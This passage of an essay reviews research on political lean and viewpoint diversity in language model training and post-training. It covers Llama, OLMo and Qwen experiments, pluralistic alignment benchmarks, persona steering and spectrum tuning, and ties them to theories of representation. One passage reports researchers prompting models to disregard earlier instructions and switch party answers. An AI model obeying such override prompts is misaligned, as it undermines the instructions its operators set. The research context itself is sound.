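Liu and colleagues also tested whether further training can correct an existing lean. They trained eleven versions of Llama on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers, then trained each version again. A second round of SFT could balance all eleven with a mixture between 40:60 and 60:40. With DPO, balanced data left the models close to where they started, and the most one-sided models needed a clear majority of answers from the other party. When DPO and then GRPO followed SFT, no mixture could balance four of the eleven Llama versions, five versions of Qwen, or eight of OLMo.

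A model's early training also affected how easily a prompt could change its answers. The researchers told Llama models trained in two stages to disregard earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. Models that were neutral after both stages switched on 58% of questions, compared with 2% for models that leaned Republican after both.

A model's leanings can spread through training data that contain no opinions. In one study, researchers had models with opposite leanings answer questions on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, then trained smaller models on those answers. In every combination tested, the smaller models picked up some of the difference between the original models' political, educational or religious leanings. Removing opinions from machine-written training data is therefore not enough to make it neutral.

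The amplification on covered questions persisted when the researchers changed the random seed or the prompt wording, added general training data, or started from models that already followed instructions. But the experiment used purpose-built data rather than web text, and the models chose from fixed options. Treating a group's most common answer as its opinion also hides dissent within the group, and on many questions the two parties' full sets of answers were quite similar. The smallest minority supplied 10% of the training data, 200 times C's share of the web documents, so the study did not test views as rare as C.

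### Political text before and after post-training

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined data that developers have used to train models. They took large random samples from four pre-training corpora, the text that base models learn to predict, and examined two post-training datasets. Two language models classified each English document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

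| Data | Use | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Right-leaning share of political documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | main pre-training of OLMo 3 | 1.77 | 36% |
| Dolmino 3 | later pre-training of OLMo 3 | 1.66 | 38% |
| RefinedWeb | pre-training of Falcon 2 | 2.27 | 31% |
| The Pile | pre-training of Pythia | 2.55 | 28% |
| SFT set | post-training of OLMo 3 | 6.29 | 14% |
| DPO set | post-training of OLMo 3 | 4.47 | 18% |

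On average, 5.4% of the pre-training documents leaned left or right, compared with 2.46% of the post-training documents. The classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true left-to-right ratios may be higher. As a check, the researchers looked at the political leanings of news outlets in three of the pre-training corpora and again found more material from the left.

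They also compared the data with what the models said on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. They took 239 statements from European voting guides, wrote 72 versions of each, and gave every version to the models 30 times. The correlation between the stances in the data and those in the models' answers averaged 0.88 across the pairs of models and datasets. For OLMo 3, it rose from 0.91 or 0.92 in the base model to 0.96 after SFT.

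The correlations show that the models' stances followed a similar pattern to those in the data, but not whether training amplified them. If every stance were twice as strong in a model as in its data, the correlation would still be perfect. Each correlation is also based on only eight issues, and the one for Pythia (0.66) was not statistically significant. As Ceron and colleagues acknowledge, the study doesn't establish that changing the data would change the models' stances.

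These findings partly support the claim that raw web text is broader than curated data. The pre-training corpora had proportionally more political material than the post-training sets, and right-leaning documents made up a larger share of it. But among the four pre-training corpora, the less curated ones were not more balanced. RefinedWeb and the Pile, which Ceron and colleagues describe as the least curated, leaned furthest left, and Dolmino 3 was slightly more balanced than Dolma 3 despite its stricter filters. The sharp change came with post-training data, which developers select to teach a model how to answer.

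Neither post-training set records the judgements of a representative panel, so the comparison doesn't show that a panel would narrow the range of views. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is also a poor measure of how many viewpoints a set covers. The small size of the post-training data is a better reason to expect gaps in it. The researchers found 941 right-leaning documents in the whole English part of the DPO set, so a viewpoint that appeared in 1% of them would have about nine examples. Dolma 3 is about 5,000 times as large and could contain many thousands of documents stating that viewpoint.

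## Can a rare viewpoint be drawn out of a trained model?

A model may learn view C from its training text but leave it out of ordinary answers. A user can try to draw C out by asking what its holders would say, or by telling the model to argue as one of them, which researchers call steering. If the model states C and its reasons as a well-informed holder would, the breadth of the web corpus has value even though most users never see it. If the result is a caricature, the 5,000 documents that state C are worth much less. A user who trusts the caricature may understand C less well than someone who has never heard of the view.

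### Three aims

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways a model could serve a divided public. Under Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window (the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time), the model presents every reasonable answer to a question. Under steerable pluralism, the model answers faithfully from whatever viewpoint someone specifies, such as a culture or a school of philosophy. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

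Suppose one person in 500 holds viewpoint C. An Overton-pluralistic model would include C in every answer, provided C counts as reasonable. A steerable model would argue for C on request but might otherwise never mention it. A distributionally pluralistic model would answer in line with C about once in 500 replies. Sorensen and colleagues note that a single model may not be able to meet all three aims.

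Each aim also has its own difficulty. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". One person in 500 is too few to meet the second condition, so C would have to qualify on its evidence, and someone would have to judge that evidence. If they admit too many weak positions, the model will present them as equal to strong ones. Steering a model by a broad label such as a nationality can produce stereotypes. A model that matches a population's distribution of opinions will also repeat the harmful ones, in proportion to how common they are.

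### Simulated survey respondents

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle et al., 2023) gives some reason to think that a particular viewpoint can be drawn out of a model. The researchers gave GPT-3 the personal backgrounds of real participants in American surveys and compared its answers with those of matching people. The answers were similar enough that they proposed using such "silicon samples" in social research. On this account, a model contains many sets of opinions, and a researcher can reach each one by describing the kind of person who has it. Rare viewpoints are a much harder case, because the study simulated broad sections of the American public, whose opinions are common in newspapers and forums.

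In the same year, Santurkar and others compared models with the US public in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. According to Sorensen and colleagues, they found that in the GPT-3 and Jurassic families, the post-trained models resembled the public less than the base models did. Sorensen and colleagues also cite the study as evidence that steering was far from solved.

They then ran a similar test themselves, using survey questions that people in many countries had answered. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance between each model's answers and a country's, where zero is a perfect match.

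| Model | US, base model | US, after post-training | Japan, base model | Japan, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 (7B) | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| LLaMA 2 (13B) | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Gemma (7B) | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

The distance between the American and Japanese publics was 0.26. After post-training, Gemma was twice that distance from the American public. The base models were already further from Americans than the Japanese were, so post-training widened an existing gap. GPT-3's scores hardly changed, but the researchers could not confirm that the two versions they compared were the same model before and after post-training.

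### Speaking for a group

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that a model can miss a group's views in at least two ways. It misportrays a group when it answers as outsiders imagine the members would, and flattens a group when its answers are more alike than the members' own. Misportrayal is likely when the corpus contains more text about a group than by it, and flattening is likely whenever training rewards the most probable answer. The researchers found both faults in four models, using studies with 3,200 participants across 16 demographic identities. They add that prompting a model with an identity means treating that identity as if it fixed a person's opinions.

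Flattening matters most for minorities within minorities. In the earlier example of a small religion, one in five older women disagreed with the rest about divorce. A model told to answer as an older woman of that faith could give the majority's position every time, which would match the views of four in five but never show the dissenting view.

The Community Alignment dataset (2025) suggests that models' ordinary answers are similarly narrow. Its makers found that people's preferences in several countries varied considerably more than current models' answers. Because raters can choose only among the answers they see, they had models write deliberately different candidate answers.

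A model may also know a view but not express it. *POW* (2025) told models to adopt personas with extreme political positions and recorded which views they would express. The models did not stay faithful to the personas, and the paper used these failures to map what each model treated as acceptable. Some refusals are deliberate, since developers train models not to produce hate speech. A user who gets an evasive answer can't tell whether the model never learned the view or was trained not to state it.

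### What steering changes inside a model

Steering would be poor evidence that a model had learned a viewpoint if it only added party slogans to the usual answer. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) looked for a deeper change, in how models represent words. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in space. The researchers built 33 scales from pairs of opposites, such as good–bad and soft–hard, each a direction in that space. They then told models to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and measured how 9,493 common words and the scales shifted.

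When Llama 3.1 8B was not instructed to adopt a political persona, a word's position on the liberal–conservative scale was unrelated to its position on the good–bad scale (a correlation of 0.02). With a liberal persona, words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" (0.75), and with a conservative persona, words nearer "conservative" were nearer "good" (0.79). Other scales also shifted, with "collective" close to "strong" and "successful" for the liberal persona but almost unrelated to them for the conservative one.

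To check these shifts against real writing, Kozlowski and colleagues trained simpler word models on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. For all 528 pairs of scales, they compared the liberal–conservative differences inside eight chat models with the differences between the two bodies of text. The average correlation was 0.64. Steering therefore seems to draw on a network of associations like the one in partisan writing, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to recover a viewpoint along with its reasoning.

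The chat models resembled one another more closely (0.84) than they resembled the partisan text. This may be due to noise in the simpler word models or to a stereotype that all eight models share. Most of the comparison text came from presenters, journalists and campaign staff, so a persona that matched it perfectly could still sound little like an ordinary voter. Few other political viewpoints have as much text available as these two. The experiment is good evidence that steering can work where data are plentiful, but it doesn't show whether steering would work for C.

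### How many viewpoints one answer covers

Researchers have only recently begun to measure Overton pluralism by asking the people who hold each view. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 Americans and asked each of them three of 60 questions about politics and values. Participants wrote their own view, then rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented it. They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants, and the researchers used these votes to group people by viewpoint. A model's answer covered a viewpoint if the people who held it rated the answer at least 4 on average. A model's score is the share of viewpoints it covers, averaged over the questions.

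On gun control, for example, the votes revealed six viewpoints. An answer that satisfied only the 61% who wanted stricter laws and a middle group of about 5% would cover two of the six, for a coverage score of 0.33. If each viewpoint were weighted in proportion to the number of people who held it, the same answer would score about 0.66.

| | Viewpoints count equally | Viewpoints weighted by holders |
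|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Imaginary answer covering one viewpoint | 0.17 | 0.52 (the largest viewpoint) |
| All eight models' answers pooled | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The typical answer covered about two viewpoints in five. Pooling the answers from all the models raised coverage to about seven in ten, because the models omitted somewhat different views. Newer models have since superseded those tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

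Rarity explains only part of these low scores. Seven of the eight models had a lower weighted score than they would have had by satisfying only the largest group, so they often failed to satisfy that group too. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group may disagree about whether an answer represents them, which makes an average of 4 hard to reach.

The benchmark is itself a panel, so it can miss rare views. About 60 people answered each question, so the middle group on gun control had roughly three people. A random sample of 60 people has an 89% chance of including nobody who holds C. A model could therefore score a perfect 1.0 while leaving out every view that rare.

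Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on the 15 political questions so that they wouldn't have to repeat the survey for each new model. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated scores, but they calculated it by using predicted ratings for one model at a time and keeping the human ratings for the other seven. Ranking all eight by their predicted scores gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked seventh by people's ratings but first by Gemini's predictions. An automated judge like this is therefore an unreliable way to tell which model covers more viewpoints.

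Newer benchmarks take their viewpoints from other sources. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), PluralEval extracts opinions from online discussions and uses a model to judge which of them an answer expresses. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) finds perspectives in book reviews by grouping reviews that raise similar combinations of points. It compares the models' reviews with an equal number of human reviews, which is fair because a small set of human reviews will also miss some perspectives.

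The scoring rule matters as much as the source. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains models to present several perspectives at once, uses the same 60 questions but scores an answer only on whether it contains at least one perspective that clearly matches a person's view. A single accurate sentence on C could be enough under that rule, whereas the original rule would require C's holders to feel that the whole answer mostly represented them.

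A model can also easily get high coverage by listing many positions, including ones that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs coverage with validity. Coverage is the share of people's viewpoints that the model presents, and validity is the share of the model's viewpoints that people support. If people hold six views and a model lists ten, five of them real, its coverage is 5/6 and its validity is 1/2. A user who asked that model for unusual opinions would have an even chance of getting an invented one.

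*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* gives a more favourable account of post-training. It attributes most of the apparent loss of variety to quality control and to longer answers, each of which combines material from several of the base model's replies. A reader may then find in one answer what she would otherwise have had to collect from many. This helps with views common enough to appear in a handful of replies. But a base model that matched its corpus would state C in only one reply in 2,000, so an answer that combined ten replies would almost never contain it.

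### Minority opinions in summaries

Summarising public comments tests a different skill, because the minority's words are in the prompt and the model does not have to recall them from training. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 Americans' opinions on each of two questions, the effects of US tariff policy and how AI had changed people's lives. Eighteen models summarised the opinions. A smaller model, trained on people's ratings of other summaries, scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

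The researchers identified minority opinions in two ways. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and counted everyone who said yes as a minority. They also used software to convert each text into numbers that represent its meaning and to find texts with few close neighbours. The software divided the average density around a text's 20 nearest neighbours by the density around the text itself, so a high ratio meant an unusual opinion. The researchers compared people only with others who took the same side on tariffs or discussed the same theme on AI, and flagged roughly the tenth with the highest ratios.

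| Minority identified by | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own judgement | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Unusual text | 0.03 | 0.04 |

All 18 models represented the self-described minorities less well than other participants, and most also represented people who wrote unusual texts less well. In a further test of 300 opinions on each of ten topics, the average gap for unusual texts was 0.036, with every model between 0.031 and 0.040. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed a gap of 0.001. The bias is consistent but modest. The scale from 0 to 1 covers eight rating points, so 0.036 is about 0.3 points on the original five-point scale, and the largest gap, 0.08, is about 0.6 points.

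The two methods picked out mostly different people, with an overlap of less than 10%. One self-described minority member wrote that she was unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, as many others had. One unusual text came from someone who used AI to help brew kombucha. Neither method isolates rare moral views, though both groups probably contain some.

The scoring model is another source of doubt because its scores correlated with people's at only about 0.48. It may also score unusual opinions lower because few of them appeared in its training data, and the comparison with random groups does not rule this out. A short summary of 1,000 opinions also has to leave most of them out, so some of the gap may come from the summarizing model giving common opinions the space their numbers warrant.

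### Training for variety

If post-training narrows a model's answers, a different kind of post-training might widen them again. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) assembles more than 90 tasks that have many valid answers, including opinion surveys, poems and draws from random distributions. Each training example describes a source, such as a particular survey respondent, then lists several of that source's outputs in random order. The model learns to predict only the outputs. Because it has little except the description to go on for the first output, it learns to spread its probability over everything the source might plausibly say. For later outputs, it learns to use the earlier ones to narrow its guess.

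The researchers applied the method to three base models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on data from sources that the training had not used. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' answers and people's on an international opinion survey. (It is on a different scale from the distances given earlier.)

| Model | Base | Standard chat version | Spectrum-tuned |
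|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across seven datasets and three models, spectrum-tuned models matched people better than their base versions did in ten cases, equally well in ten and worse in one. They also produced more variety. On tasks where software could check whether answers were valid, 100 replies from spectrum-tuned Gemma contained about 40 different valid answers, compared with about six from the better of its base and chat versions.

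In another test, models predicted an individual's answers to the World Values Survey from her earlier ones. Gemma's chat version was right nearly as often as the base model, 40.4% of the time against 42.1%. But its average loss was 4.10, against 1.50 for the base model and 1.36 after spectrum tuning. These losses mean that the three versions typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 2%, 22% and 26%, respectively. When the chat version was wrong, it was usually very confident, and this mistake is most likely to affect people with uncommon opinions. Llama's chat version was much closer to its base model, with a loss of 1.76 against 1.57.

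Models trained with spectrum tuning did about as well as base models on general tasks with a single right answer, but worse than the chat versions that people normally use. Nobody has yet shown in these experiments that one model can be a first-rate assistant and also sample opinions faithfully.

The survey measure also barely reflects whether a model expresses views as rare as C. If a model matched a population perfectly except that it never gave C's answer, its divergence would be at most about 0.001, and the best score in the table is 77 times that.

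### Thin data or post-training?

When a model describes a rare viewpoint poorly, comparing its base and chat versions can reveal the cause. If the base version states the viewpoint well after seeing a few examples of writing by people who hold it, but the chat version does not after seeing the same examples, post-training is the cause. If both versions fail without examples but succeed once the prompt includes a good statement of the viewpoint, they learned too little about it from the training text.

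A comparison of base and chat models suggests that post-training causes much of the failure to match public opinion. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues gave both versions the same examples of people's opinions, preferences and other varied outputs. The chat versions were significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in seven. On tests of general knowledge and skill, they were more accurate in eight of 24 comparisons and less accurate in two, so they had not entirely lost the ability to learn from examples.

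The damage also seems repairable. When the researchers applied spectrum tuning to the chat versions, the average divergence from people's answers fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as when they started from the base models. But a lean that developers train in repeatedly may be hard to remove, as it was in the Llama models that leaned Republican after both stages of training.

Scarce data is also an unlikely explanation for the poor summaries, because the models' input included every opinion. Misportrayal of a group is more likely to come from the training corpus, and post-training cannot supply views that the group's members never wrote down.

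When the training data include little writing by people who hold a view, a user can paste a few pages of it into the prompt. This may well work better than relying on what the model learned in training, but the corpus then deserves less credit for the result, because a panel member's written statement would work just as well as a web page.

None of these studies tested a moral view held by one person in 500. Researchers could do so by recruiting people from a forum where such a view is common, mixing the model's statements of the view with statements written by people who hold it, and asking the recruits which ones they would sign. If they signed the model's statements as often as the ones people wrote, the view would have survived training in a usable form.

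Steering also requires someone to know that C exists. A developer who has never heard of it could ask a base model the open question many times and read the answers. If the model reproduced its corpus's proportions exactly, she would need about 6,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing C at least once. She would then have to notice it among the other answers and find out whether anyone really believes it, whereas a panel member who holds C can bring it up.

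## Does learning values call for every viewpoint, or for viewpoints in proportion?

A developer who finds view C among a model's answers, or hears it from a panel member, still has to decide how much it should count. Only one person in 500 holds C. If C includes a consideration that the other 499 have overlooked, its rarity is no reason to ignore it. But if people are arguing about a rule that binds everyone, it seems unfair to give C as much influence as a view that half the population holds. Political theorists have long debated the same choice for legislatures, and one influential answer is that breadth and proportion suit different tasks.

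### Understanding a question and settling it

Jane Mansbridge's *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (*Journal of Politics*, 1999) distinguishes two functions of a representative assembly. In deliberation, members try to understand which policies would be good for the country, which would be good for their own constituents, and where groups' interests conflict. In aggregation, they reach a decision that people with conflicting interests can accept as legitimate.

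Deliberation calls for at least one speaker for every group that could add relevant information or insight. Aggregation calls for weight in proportion to numbers, for the same reason that each citizen gets one vote. In 1981, two critics objected to a US law that required citizens on health advisory boards to be broadly representative of the local population, arguing that nobody would think of representing left-handers or redheads. Mansbridge answers that a body deciding on the design of surgical instruments should hear from left-handers, and that left-handers should have proportional weight whenever their interests conflict with other people's. On most questions, left-handers need neither a speaker nor proportional weight.

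The two functions also differ in who can perform them. A right-handed legislator who fears losing left-handers' votes will vote as they wish, which is all that aggregation requires. To contribute left-handers' perspective to a discussion, she would have to learn it by reading, talking with them or living with them. Even then, she may not know enough when the discussion takes an unexpected turn.

Mansbridge calls the minimum needed for deliberation a "threshold" presence, an idea she credits to several writers, including Will Kymlicka in *Group Representation in Canadian Politics* (1993). Applied to sources of values, threshold presence is the smallest number of holders or statements of a viewpoint that allows others to hear and understand it, which in theory is one.

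### The case for hearing every viewpoint

John Stuart Mill made the classic argument for listening to dissenters in *On Liberty* (1859). A minority opinion may be true, in which case people who suppress it lose the chance to correct a mistake. It may contain part of the truth that the common opinion leaves out. Even if it is false, people who never have to answer it forget the reasons for their own beliefs. None of these benefits depends on how many people hold the opinion. Mill also thought that people should hear an opinion from someone who believes it, because its opponents tend to present it badly.

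However, Mill argued against silencing a view, which doesn't settle how much influence the view should have on a decision. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he supported proportional representation in Parliament, which would give minorities seats in line with their numbers.

Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008), in *Discursive Representation*, go further and argue that policy improves when people criticise it from every relevant vantage point, however many people share each one. They would represent "discourses", the sets of concepts and assumptions through which people make sense of an issue. They list four in criminal justice. One explains crime by the psychology of criminals and supports retribution, another treats crime as a rational choice and supports deterrence, a third stresses social causes and supports social policy, and a fourth stresses offenders' isolation from society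 and supports restorative justice. The popularity of each explanation is little evidence of which policy would reduce crime. Even a vantage point that nobody holds may be useful, as when the Catholic Church appointed a devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood.

Dryzek and Niemeyer add that proportional representation may silence people at the margins. They cite research on group polarisation, which found that people who lean one way before a discussion tend to move further in that direction during it. If most of the population leans one way, a proportional assembly starts with the same lean and may end up more extreme than the population. Giving the minority more than its proportional share of seats could prevent this. The argument has little bearing on panels whose members rate answers separately at home, since it depends on discussion.

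A head count also treats each person as having a single viewpoint. Dryzek and Niemeyer recall the philosopher Mark Sagoff's example of people who would enjoy a ski resort as customers but, as citizens, oppose building it in a wilderness. A panel that records one choice from each member misses this conflict. The web may contain both sides, in a holiday review and a protest letter by the same person. Some discourses may appeal slightly to many people without fully appealing to anyone, so a count of their supporters would come to zero.

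Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers developed, makes the narrower claim that members of marginalised groups are more likely than members of dominant groups to understand how unjust power works. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* (Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an expert panel on sexual harassment in a field dominated by white men. According to the theory, a group of women, especially one that included minority women, would be more likely to produce effective proposals than a group of white men.

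Standpoint theory supports hearing some rare viewpoints but not all of them. The philosopher Sandra Harding, a leading standpoint theorist, wants science to include groups that it has excluded from decisions affecting their lives. She contrasts this with "mere diversity", which would bring in every political perspective, including white supremacism. Standpoint theory gives no special reason to listen to View C if the people who hold it are a few aristocrats rather than an oppressed group.

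Steel and colleagues explain that people develop a standpoint through critical discussion with others who share the aim of opposing oppression, rather than automatically by belonging to a group. A random panel might include one member of a small group who has never talked about her situation with anyone like her. A forum where patients have argued for years about their treatment is closer to what the theory describes. In this respect standpoint theory supports using web text, provided the forum's posts remain in the data after crawling and filtering.

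Critics of standpoint theory object that no group has a single standpoint. Mansbridge notes that feminist organisations tended to describe "sisterhood" in terms of white middle-class women's concerns, and that Black feminists who challenged them wrote in turn of a single "Afrocentric standpoint". Kymlicka raises a similar problem for the claim that only members of a group can represent it. He asks whether, if men cannot represent women, white women can represent women of colour, or Asian women can represent African-Caribbean women. By that reasoning, each group divides into smaller ones until nobody can represent anyone else. Yet he accepts that people have a limited ability, and often a limited willingness, to imagine other lives. That is enough to support a modest version of standpoint theory, in which people who live with a problem are more likely to notice some parts of it and so are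 worth asking, though they may still be wrong about what to do.

### The case for proportion

Equal respect for persons is the simplest argument for proportion. When people disagree about a rule that will bind all of them, nobody's wishes should count for more because she writes more or has a more unusual opinion. A web corpus violates this principle because a view's weight in it depends on the number of documents, not the number of people. If 1% of a population holds a view, and each of them writes 50 times as many documents on the question as each person in the other 99%, that 1% will supply about a third of the documents.

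Readers can easily mistake repetition for popularity. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) told 177 students about a focus group of New Jersey homeowners who had discussed preserving open land. Some students read three supportive comments, each from a different homeowner. Others read the same three comments from one homeowner, and the rest read a single comment. All the students then estimated how many of the state's homeowners supported preserving open land.

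| Comments the students read | Average estimate of support among homeowners |
|---|---|
| Three, from three people | 72% |
| Three, from one person | 66% |
| One | 57% |

One man who made his point three times raised the estimate by nine percentage points, while three separate people raised it by 15. The pattern remained among the 137 students who correctly remembered how many people had spoken, so forgetting who had said what does not fully explain it.

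Dryzek and Niemeyer cite these experiments as evidence against proportional representation in discussions, arguing that a message's weight depends more on repetition than on how many people support it. In the New Jersey experiment, though, three speakers had more effect than one speaker who made three comments. A second experiment, in which 60 students read about employees' views on hiring a chief executive, found the opposite. The results are better read as a warning that repetition makes a view seem more popular than it is, so finding out how many people hold it requires counting them.

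Legitimacy is another argument for proportion, because people who lose a decision have more reason to accept it if they had the same say as everyone else. Kymlicka describes Canadians' complaints that 11 middle-class, able-bodied white men had negotiated the country's constitution. At the time, women made up more than half of Canada's population but 13% of its federal MPs. But the negotiators held elected office, and on the traditional view, election makes someone a representative regardless of sex or background.

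Nobody elects a panel, so its claim to represent people rests on resemblance. Kymlicka points out that anyone who thinks representation is only resemblance should want to replace elections with a lottery, which is how organisers choose random panels. Mansbridge thinks a national legislature chosen by lottery would lose too much skill, but her experience of town meetings led her to consider a roughly random group of citizens a plausible, though far from ideal, assembly. Panel members comparing a chatbot's answers probably need less skill than legislators drafting a law. The people who wrote the text in a web corpus were not elected and do not resemble the population, so they have neither claim to represent it.

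### Equal shares for unequal groups

"Diversity," like "representative," can mean breadth or proportion. Steel and colleagues call a group diverse in the egalitarian sense if it divides evenly among the relevant categories, and diverse in the representative sense if its proportions match those of a chosen population. In their example, nearly everyone at a 2017 Sikh festival in Vancouver was Sikh, so the crowd had almost no religious diversity in the egalitarian sense. But if North America's Sikh sects attended in proportion to their size, the crowd was diverse in the representative sense relative to North American Sikhs. In a third sense, which Steel and colleagues call normic, people are diverse if they differ from whoever counts as the norm. The crowd was also diverse in this sense, because most Canadians who belong to a religion are Christians. Standpoint theory relies on the normic sense.

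Coverage requires only that each viewpoint appear at least once. Egalitarian diversity goes further and gives every viewpoint an equal share of influence, so each person with a rare view would have far more influence than each person with a common one. The table shows this for a question with four viewpoints.

| Viewpoint | Share of people | Share of influence | Influence per holder (average person = 1) |
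|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 60% | 25% | 0.4 |
| Second | 30% | 25% | 0.8 |
| Third | 9.8% | 25% | 2.6 |
| C | 0.2% | 25% | 125 |

Each person who holds C would have 300 times the influence of someone with the most common view. The shares would also depend on how an analyst sorted the answers into viewpoints. If supporters of the most common view persuaded the analyst that they held two distinct viewpoints, their combined influence would rise from 25% to 40%. Giving each viewpoint an equal share may suit dividing speaking time in a discussion, but it is a poor way to settle a dispute.

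Strict proportion has the opposite fault. Steel and colleagues warn that minority perspectives are likely to be drowned out in a discussion group that mirrors a lopsided population. They describe a panel on ethical rules for a human tissue bank in British Columbia. Its organisers kept most groups roughly in line with the census, but guaranteed at least two seats each to First Nations people and to people with genetic or chronic disabilities. The tissue bank could affect both groups more than most, and two seats gave them a presence without equal numbers.

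### Why minorities want numbers even in a discussion

In theory, one speaker is enough to present a group's viewpoint, but Mansbridge gives four reasons why disadvantaged groups usually need more in practice. All four are about people meeting in a room, so some apply better than others to text, whose writers are not there to defend it.

Her first reason is synergy. Several representatives together produce more ideas, and sometimes better ones, especially when they need to work out a challenge to prevailing opinion. *"A Contingent 'Yes'" Revisited* (Mansbridge, 2023) gives the example of the Black Maternal Health Caucus in the US Congress, whose members developed ideas on an issue where political positions had not yet settled. Text can record such a conversation, as a long forum thread does, but the participants can't continue it when a developer has a new question.

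Minorities may also need a critical mass. Members of a small group may not speak frankly until enough of them are present, and others may doubt that a lone speaker's view is widely shared in her group. Mansbridge's 1999 article describes a 16-member Illinois commission that proposed requiring men accused of rape to show that the woman had consented. The proposal raised particular difficulties for Black women because of the history of lynching and continuing racism in the police. The commission had one Black woman, and Mansbridge says it isn't clear how deeply, if at all, it discussed those difficulties. Fear of speaking matters less once an author has published her view, perhaps under a pseudonym. Text does less to settle doubts about how many people share that view, because a hundred documents may all come from one person.

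A legislature does much of its detailed work in committees, and one member cannot sit on all of them. This limit hardly matters for text, because a developer can copy a document as often as she likes. But a document covers only the topics its author chose, so a small religion's essay on divorce may not help with a question about organ donation.

Mansbridge considers variety within the group the most important reason. She thinks Congress represented African Americans much better with both William Gray and George Crockett than it would have with only one. Gray chaired the House Budget Committee and did not support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget, while Crockett condemned the State Department for refusing Yasser Arafat a visa. The same reasoning applies fully to text. Ten essays by ten members of a religion can show disagreements that ten essays by its leader would leave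 out, so a developer should consider the number of authors as well as the number of documents.

The number of documents expressing a view also matters because language models tend to learn common patterns first. A careful reader can learn a view from one good essay, but a model may never learn C from a handful of documents. A training corpus therefore likely needs many statements of C, even if one would be enough in a prompt.

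People who are present can also respond to events that no author foresaw. In 1993, Senator Jesse Helms added an amendment to an unrelated bill. The amendment would have renewed the United Daughters of the Confederacy's patent on a design that included the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black senator, objected and persuaded enough colleagues to defeat it. Mansbridge believes that it would otherwise have passed unnoticed. A web corpus may contain thousands of pages on why the flag offends people, but none of their authors was watching the amendment. A model trained on those pages might connect them to the amendment if someone asked it to check the bill. Likewise, a panel member could object only if the organiser showed her the amendment.

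### Do numbers show who is right?

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a result now known as the jury theorem. Suppose a question has a right answer and a wrong one, and each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of choosing the right one. If *n* is odd, the chance that the majority is right is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

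Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. If *p* is even slightly above one half, the chance rises towards certainty as the group grows.

The theorem requires independent judgements, which copied text does not provide. The table assumes that each author or panel member is right 55% of the time. In the last row, 11 authors each wrote 91 documents and never changed their minds.

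| Source | Independent judgements | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of 101 people | 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 documents by 1,001 authors | 1,001 | 99.9% |
| 1,001 documents by 11 authors | 11 | 63% |

The panel is better evidence than ten times as many documents written by 11 people. But its members may not be fully independent either, since they may have read the same newspapers, or one of them may have swayed the rest before the vote.

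If each person is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger group is more likely to have a wrong majority. With *p* at 45%, the chance that the majority is right falls to 16% for the panel and about 0.1% for the 1,001 independent authors. People could easily be wrong this often on a moral question where most of them share a prejudice. The theorem also assumes that the question has a right answer, which philosophers dispute for at least some moral questions.

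Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't justify proportional weight. Suppose two answers are equally likely to be right before anyone votes. If each voter is right 55% of the time, each vote in the majority's lead multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. A lead of 20 votes raises the odds to about 55 to 1, whether the vote was 60 to 40 or 510 to 490. Someone who treated votes purely as evidence would side with the majority almost completely in both cases, instead of giving the minority 40% or 49% of the influence. The case for proportional weight therefore has to rest mainly on fairness, not on the idea that popular views are more likely to be true.

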